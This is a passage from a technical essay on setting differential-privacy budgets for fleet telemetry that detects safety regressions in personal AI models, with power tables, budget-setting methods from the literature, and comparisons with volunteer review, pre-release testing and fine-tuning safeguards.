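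Splitting the noise among phones offers almost no protection against this attack. *Dealing Doubt* (2024) points out that each device's share of the noise shrinks as the number of participants grows, so if the fake devices add none, almost no noise protects the target. In the running example at ε = 0.1 with 10,000 phones, a real phone adds no noise more than 99.9% of the time, so the collector would almost always learn the user's exact bit. Randomised response still protects the user, but it is the method most vulnerable to false reports.

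A sealed system that adds all the noise itself avoids both weaknesses, as long as every step is private. In Google's white paper, Cheu and colleagues describe an attack on an insecure version of the step that chooses the cap on contributions. The step estimates the 83rd percentile of how many groups each upload belongs to. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 fake uploads that belong to one group and 17 that belong to two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of groups, the 83rd value is always Alice's, so an exact percentile would reveal whether her upload belongs to "embarrassing". Even if the system kept the percentile hidden, the amount of noise in the final totals would depend on it and could reveal it. Google therefore calculates the percentile with differential privacy too.

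## Choosing a privacy budget: a complete worked design

A working monitor has all the losses described so far, so a developer choosing ε has to combine them in one calculation. In this example, a fleet has a million personal models, of which 100,000 report each week to a trusted collector. The classifier on each phone has a weekly sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The collector publishes one noisy count of flags a week, and a year of counts may use a total ε of at most 1 for any user. Since some phones may report every week, each count gets ε = 1/52, or about 0.019.

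### One week's test

A healthy fleet sends 1,890 flags a week on average, 990 of them false. If the true rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the count rises by 445. A rise to 1.1% adds only 89. Chance variation has a standard deviation of 43 flags and the privacy noise has one of 74, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 85.

Let $n$ be the number of reports, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the shares of reports with a flag before and after the regression, including false flags. The normal approximation for a test with a 1% false-alarm rate is

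$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{n(p_1-p_0)-2.33\sqrt{n\,p_0(1-p_0)+2/\varepsilon^2}}{\sqrt{n\,p_1(1-p_1)+2/\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The formula gives 99.8% for the half-point rise and 10% for the tenth-of-a-point rise.

Both figures are too high, because large errors are more common with Laplace noise than with a bell curve. The approximation puts the threshold 198 flags above the healthy average, where the real false-alarm rate is 1.6%. With this much privacy noise, the chance that a healthy count exceeds its average by $t$ is very nearly

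$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\tfrac12 s^2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon t\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance from chance alone. Setting this to 1% gives $t=\ln 50/\varepsilon+s^2\varepsilon/2$, or 203 + 18 = 221 flags. At that threshold, the weekly test catches 99.0% of half-point rises and only 5.6% of tenth-of-a-point rises. The noise distribution of Awan and Slavković gives practically the same results at such a small ε.

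If each phone adds its own noise at the same budget, the test detects the half-point rise about 1% of the time, no more often than it gives a false alarm. A budget of ε = 1 per week, or 52 per year, increases the detection rate to 19%. These two figures need no correction because the total of 100,000 randomly flipped bits closely follows a bell curve.

### Power at other budgets and fleet sizes

The table gives the power of one weekly test with a trusted collector and a 1% false-alarm rate, calculated from the exact tails of the noise distribution. Each yearly budget is split evenly over 52 weeks.

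| Yearly ε | Reports per week | Rise of 0.1 points | Rise of 0.5 points | Rise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 6% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 6% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4% | 67% | over 99% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 38% | over 99% | over 99% |
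| 10 | 1,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

When privacy noise dominates, collecting ten times as many reports makes up for cutting the privacy budget to a tenth. *The Test of Tests* (2023) derives a similar rule for a private test built on a noisy count, where dividing ε by $k$ requires at most $k$ times as much data. When sampling error dominates, the extra data needed can be modest. In experiments on two-by-two tables, *Differentially Private Chi-Squared Hypothesis Testing* (2016) found that private testing needed fewer than 3,000 additional samples to match the power of the ordinary test.

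Changing which 100,000 phones report each week also improves detection. If a different tenth of the fleet reports each week, no phone reports more than six times a year, so each count can use ε = 1/6 instead of 1/52. The noise shrinks to a standard deviation of about 8, and the chance of catching a tenth-of-a-point rise goes from 6% to 38% with the same yearly privacy guarantee. The collector or the phones would have to enforce the limit of six. Having all one million phones report every week works even better, but requires ten times as much processing.

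Gaussian noise, which gives the looser privacy guarantee that includes δ, would improve detection in a fixed group of 100,000. When δ is one in a million, the noise has a standard deviation of about 30, as found earlier, and the chance of detecting the small rise is about 26%.

The column for the smallest rise is somewhat suspect at any budget. If the classifier's specificity slips from 99% to 98.9%, a fleet with no regression sends 99 more flags a week, more than the 89 that a real regression of a tenth of a percentage point would add. A developer who can't keep specificity steady to within a tenth of a point gains little by raising ε to detect changes that small.

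### Pooling several weeks

The developer can add up weekly counts that the collector has already published, which uses no more of the budget. Over four weeks, a rise of a tenth of a point adds 356 flags, while the combined standard deviation only doubles, to 170.

Alternatively, the collector can keep the exact counts sealed for four weeks and add noise once to their total. One user can now contribute up to four flags, but the total can use four weeks' worth of the budget. The noise scale is therefore 4 ÷ (4/52) = 52, the same as for a single week.

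| Weeks pooled | Adding published counts | Adding noise once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 37% | 77% |
| 8 | 72% | 99% |
| 13 | 92% | over 99% |

These are the chances of catching a tenth-of-a-point rise that lasts the whole period, if flags vary independently from week to week.

Adding noise once is clearly better for detecting small regressions, but the developer learns nothing until the four-week period ends. A half-point regression gives 5,000 more users a week an unsafe reply. A weekly test would usually catch it after one week, so waiting for the four-week total means another 15,000 cases, counting each user once for every week affected. A small regression that begins partway through a period is diluted in that period's total, and the developer may wait almost eight weeks for a total that contains it in full.

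Splitting the budget equally between weekly counts and separate four-week totals works worse than spending it all on weekly counts and adding them up. With the split, the weekly test's power against the half-point rise drops from 99% to 60%, and the four-week test detects the small rise only 28% of the time. Summing four full-budget weekly counts does better on both tests, so a developer who needs quick warnings should publish weekly counts and also test their running sums. The extra tests will add to the false alarms, which weekly tests at the 1% level already produce about once every two years.

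### Two harms to the same users

Raising ε increases the risk that somebody will learn something about a user, but it also shortens the time users spend with models that have become less safe. The next table compares these harms for the half-point regression, with the same 100,000 phones reporting every week. It assumes that the developer relies only on weekly tests and fixes the problem as soon as an alarm sounds.

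| Yearly ε | A 1% suspicion about one reporter can rise to | Average wait for an alarm | Extra user-weeks with an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 42 weeks | 212,000 |
| 0.35 | 1.4% | 5 weeks | 26,000 |
| 0.69 | 2.0% | 1.1 weeks | 5,500 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.0 weeks | 5,100 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.0 weeks | 5,000 |

Running sums would shorten the long waits. But raising the budget above about 1 greatly weakens users' privacy protection for almost no benefit, at least for a regression of this size.

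The middle rows come from a method for turning a tolerable risk into a budget, which Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose for statistical agencies. The agency decides how far a release may raise an observer's odds of learning someone's secret because that person took part. If the limit is a factor of $B$, the budget is

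$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\ln B.$$

The limit can depend on what the observer already believes. Their example is a study of Crohn's disease in which about half the participants have the disease, compared with 1 in 800 of the population. They accept a fivefold increase there, which allows ε = 0.80, because an observer learns a lot just from knowing that somebody took part. The limit is only a factor of 2 for an observer who learns nothing from participation itself. This strictest case sets the budget at ε = 0.35.

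For the weekly bit, the ½ in the formula is stricter than necessary. Pathiraja and Reiter define privacy by adding or removing a person, so comparing two possible values for the same person takes two steps. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 moves a count by only 1, and comparing the two values directly allows ε = ln 2, or 0.69, for the same factor of 2. The larger ε raises the weekly test's power from 20% to 90% against the half-point rise.

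#### Economic accounts

*Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) treats the choice of $\varepsilon$ as a deal between an analyst and participants who want to be paid for their risk. Suppose a person expects privacy-related harm of $E$ dollars even without taking part. Taking part can multiply that expected harm by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a payment of $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)E$ covers the largest possible increase. The analyst then looks for an $\varepsilon$ and a number of participants that fit both the analyst's payment budget and the required accuracy.

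In one example from Hsu and colleagues, an analyst has $30,000 to estimate a proportion to within five points with 95% confidence. Film ratings are cheap to study because a leak might cost someone $2,500 but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if they don't take part, so $E$, their expected cost without taking part, is 25 cents. Smokers who fear a $1,274 rise in their insurance premiums are too expensive to study, because the insurer may well find out even if they don't take part. Hsu and colleagues put that chance at 20%, which makes $E$ about $255.

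Hsu and colleagues also find that a private study can cost less than an ordinary one. The film study needs 20,000 participants at ε = 0.0083, but payments to them total only about $40. An ordinary study needs at least 115 people and costs about $575, assuming it exposes one participant in 500. The comparison depends heavily on that exposure rate, and they call their model of ordinary studies crude.

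If exposure would cost a user $1,000 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening even without the monitor, compensating 100,000 reporters would cost about $17,000 a year at ε = 1 and $1,100 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 10, the formula gives $2,200 per person, which is more than the harm itself. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw for large privacy budgets.

Payments to reporters don't account for everyone else who benefits. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) treats privacy and accuracy as public goods, like clean air, whose levels a society has to choose for everybody. The best ε is the one at which the value of a little more accuracy equals the value of the privacy lost to get it. This partly fits safety monitoring. An alarm protects all million users, but if the same 100,000 people always report, they bear the privacy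 risk for the rest. Rotating the reporters would be fairer as well as more accurate.

Abowd and Schmutte use the example of US school funding, which depends on counts of disadvantaged children in about 13,000 districts. Noise in the counts misdirects money. With equal weight on privacy and accuracy, the best ε is 2.52, and the typical error is about $2,500 per district. Because misallocation affects the whole population, they also consider giving accuracy more weight, which raises the best ε to 4.74. At ε = 0.1, the error reaches $63,000 per district, or about $18 per pupil.

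The optimum of 2.52 depends on the unit of money, because the calculation weighs dollars of privacy loss against *squared* dollars of misallocation. Redoing it in cents gives about 11.7, so 2.52 should not be taken literally. Abowd and Schmutte present the example as a stylised illustration and say that far better measurements of how people value privacy are needed.

Their cube-root rule is more informative. Laplace noise has variance 2/ε², so the gain from a slightly larger ε shrinks as 1/ε³, and society would have to care eight times as much about privacy to justify halving ε. But the rule assumes that every reduction in error is worth having. For a monitor, changing ε makes little difference to safety outside the narrow range of budgets where the monitor's power rises from near 0 to near 1.

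#### Strict and loose budgets

The argument for strict budgets is that the guarantee loses its meaning as ε grows. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that vulnerability grows exponentially with ε, so reasoning that is sound for small budgets fails for large ones. Hsu and colleagues describe a program that satisfies differential privacy with ε = 14 even though it publishes one targeted person's record 99% of the time when that person is in the data. Otherwise, it picks at random from a million possible records.

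A user who reports for ten years at ε = 1 a year accumulates a total ε of 10, and other telemetry from the same phone adds to it. A developer who uses a whole year's acceptable budget on one safety bit has none left that year for other telemetry.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) argues that people worry too much about the exact value of ε. What the guarantee covers and the order of magnitude of ε matter more, and insisting on a tiny ε may lead organisations to choose methods with no guarantee. The original coin-flip surveys had an ε of about 1.1, which was low enough for people to trust them.

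Cyffers also notes that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks when there are many possible answers. Suppose a phone reports one of 3,790 emoji by randomised response. At ε = 1.1 the report is wrong 99.92% of the time, and the phone needs ε = 9.3 to send the true emoji with 75% probability. This argument doesn't apply to a safety bit, which has only two values, so a phone at ε = 9.3 would send the true bit 99.99% of the time.

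The claim about orders of magnitude also needs a qualification. With 100,000 reports a week, raising the budget from 0.35 to 0.69 determines whether the monitor works. When the whole fleet reports, the monitor catches the half-point rise almost every time with either budget.

Cyffers also warns that a developer can report a much smaller ε just by asking users to trust a central server, without making the phones' messages any more private. This design's yearly ε of 1 is therefore meaningful only if the collector really is sealed.

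In practice, accuracy often determines the choice of ε. According to *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022), US Census Bureau researchers described a project in which a practitioner drew graphs of accuracy against privacy loss, and the resulting ε was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisioned. A safety team shown only the table of power would also be tempted to choose a high ε. Recruiting more reporters is usually better. Going from 100,000 reports to a million at ε = 1 improves detection of small regressions more than staying at 100,000 and raising ε to 10.

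### Other ways of finding a regression

Two regressions are convenient for comparing private telemetry with alternatives that avoid its noise. The first is the half-point rise across the fleet, which the worked design catches 99% of the time. The second is a severe failure in one model in 1,000 that raises the user's weekly chance of an unsafe reply from 1% to 50%. This failure adds only about 44 flags to the weekly count, so the design catches it about 2% of the time.

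Suppose 10,000 users volunteer to let the developer read their conversations, and reviewers judge them without error. An exact weekly count would detect the half-point rise about 98% of the time, with a tenth as many people as the private design. About ten of the volunteers would have the severe failure, and the developer could test their models directly, which no private count allows. The developer could also discover failures that no classifier was built to detect.

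Each volunteer bears much more risk than a private reporter. With the invented $1,000 harm and the 1 in 500 exposure rate from Hsu and colleagues, compensating the volunteers would cost $20,000, slightly more than compensating ten times as many private reporters. The sample may also be biased. Hsu and colleagues warn that people with the most to lose will decline a payment that doesn't cover their risk, and those people's models may have learned from the most sensitive data.

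**Testing before release.** Before an update affects any user, a developer can fine-tune trial adapters on synthetic or donated histories and question them without limit, without using any privacy budget. If the update raises the failure rate on test questions from 1% to 1.5%, detecting it at the running example's standard takes about 6,200 answers, or 31 from each of 200 trial adapters. Detecting the severe failure requires histories that trigger it. Even if the trial histories are representative, a set of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one, and a 90% chance takes about 2,300 histories. The 18% chance is still far better than the monitor's 2%, but synthetic histories may leave out the unusual users who matter.

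**Safeguards during fine-tuning.** Preventing a regression is better than detecting it. In the LLaMA2-7B experiment described earlier, replaying safety examples during training kept the model refusing nearly all harmful requests. In the earlier example fleet, where one user in 100 sends such a request each week, this would prevent a rise of about 0.65 percentage points in the share of users who get an unsafe reply. The safeguard also protects people who never send a report, and it uses none of the privacy budget. However, it slightly reduced accuracy and, in one test, caused many more needless refusals.

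The evidence for the safeguard covers refusals, and nobody has shown that it preserves an assistant's judgement about private information. A software update could also accidentally disable the safeguard, or a user could deliberately remove it. A developer would therefore do well to work first on the safeguard and on testing trial adapters, then use private counts to check that the fleet behaves as the tests predicted.
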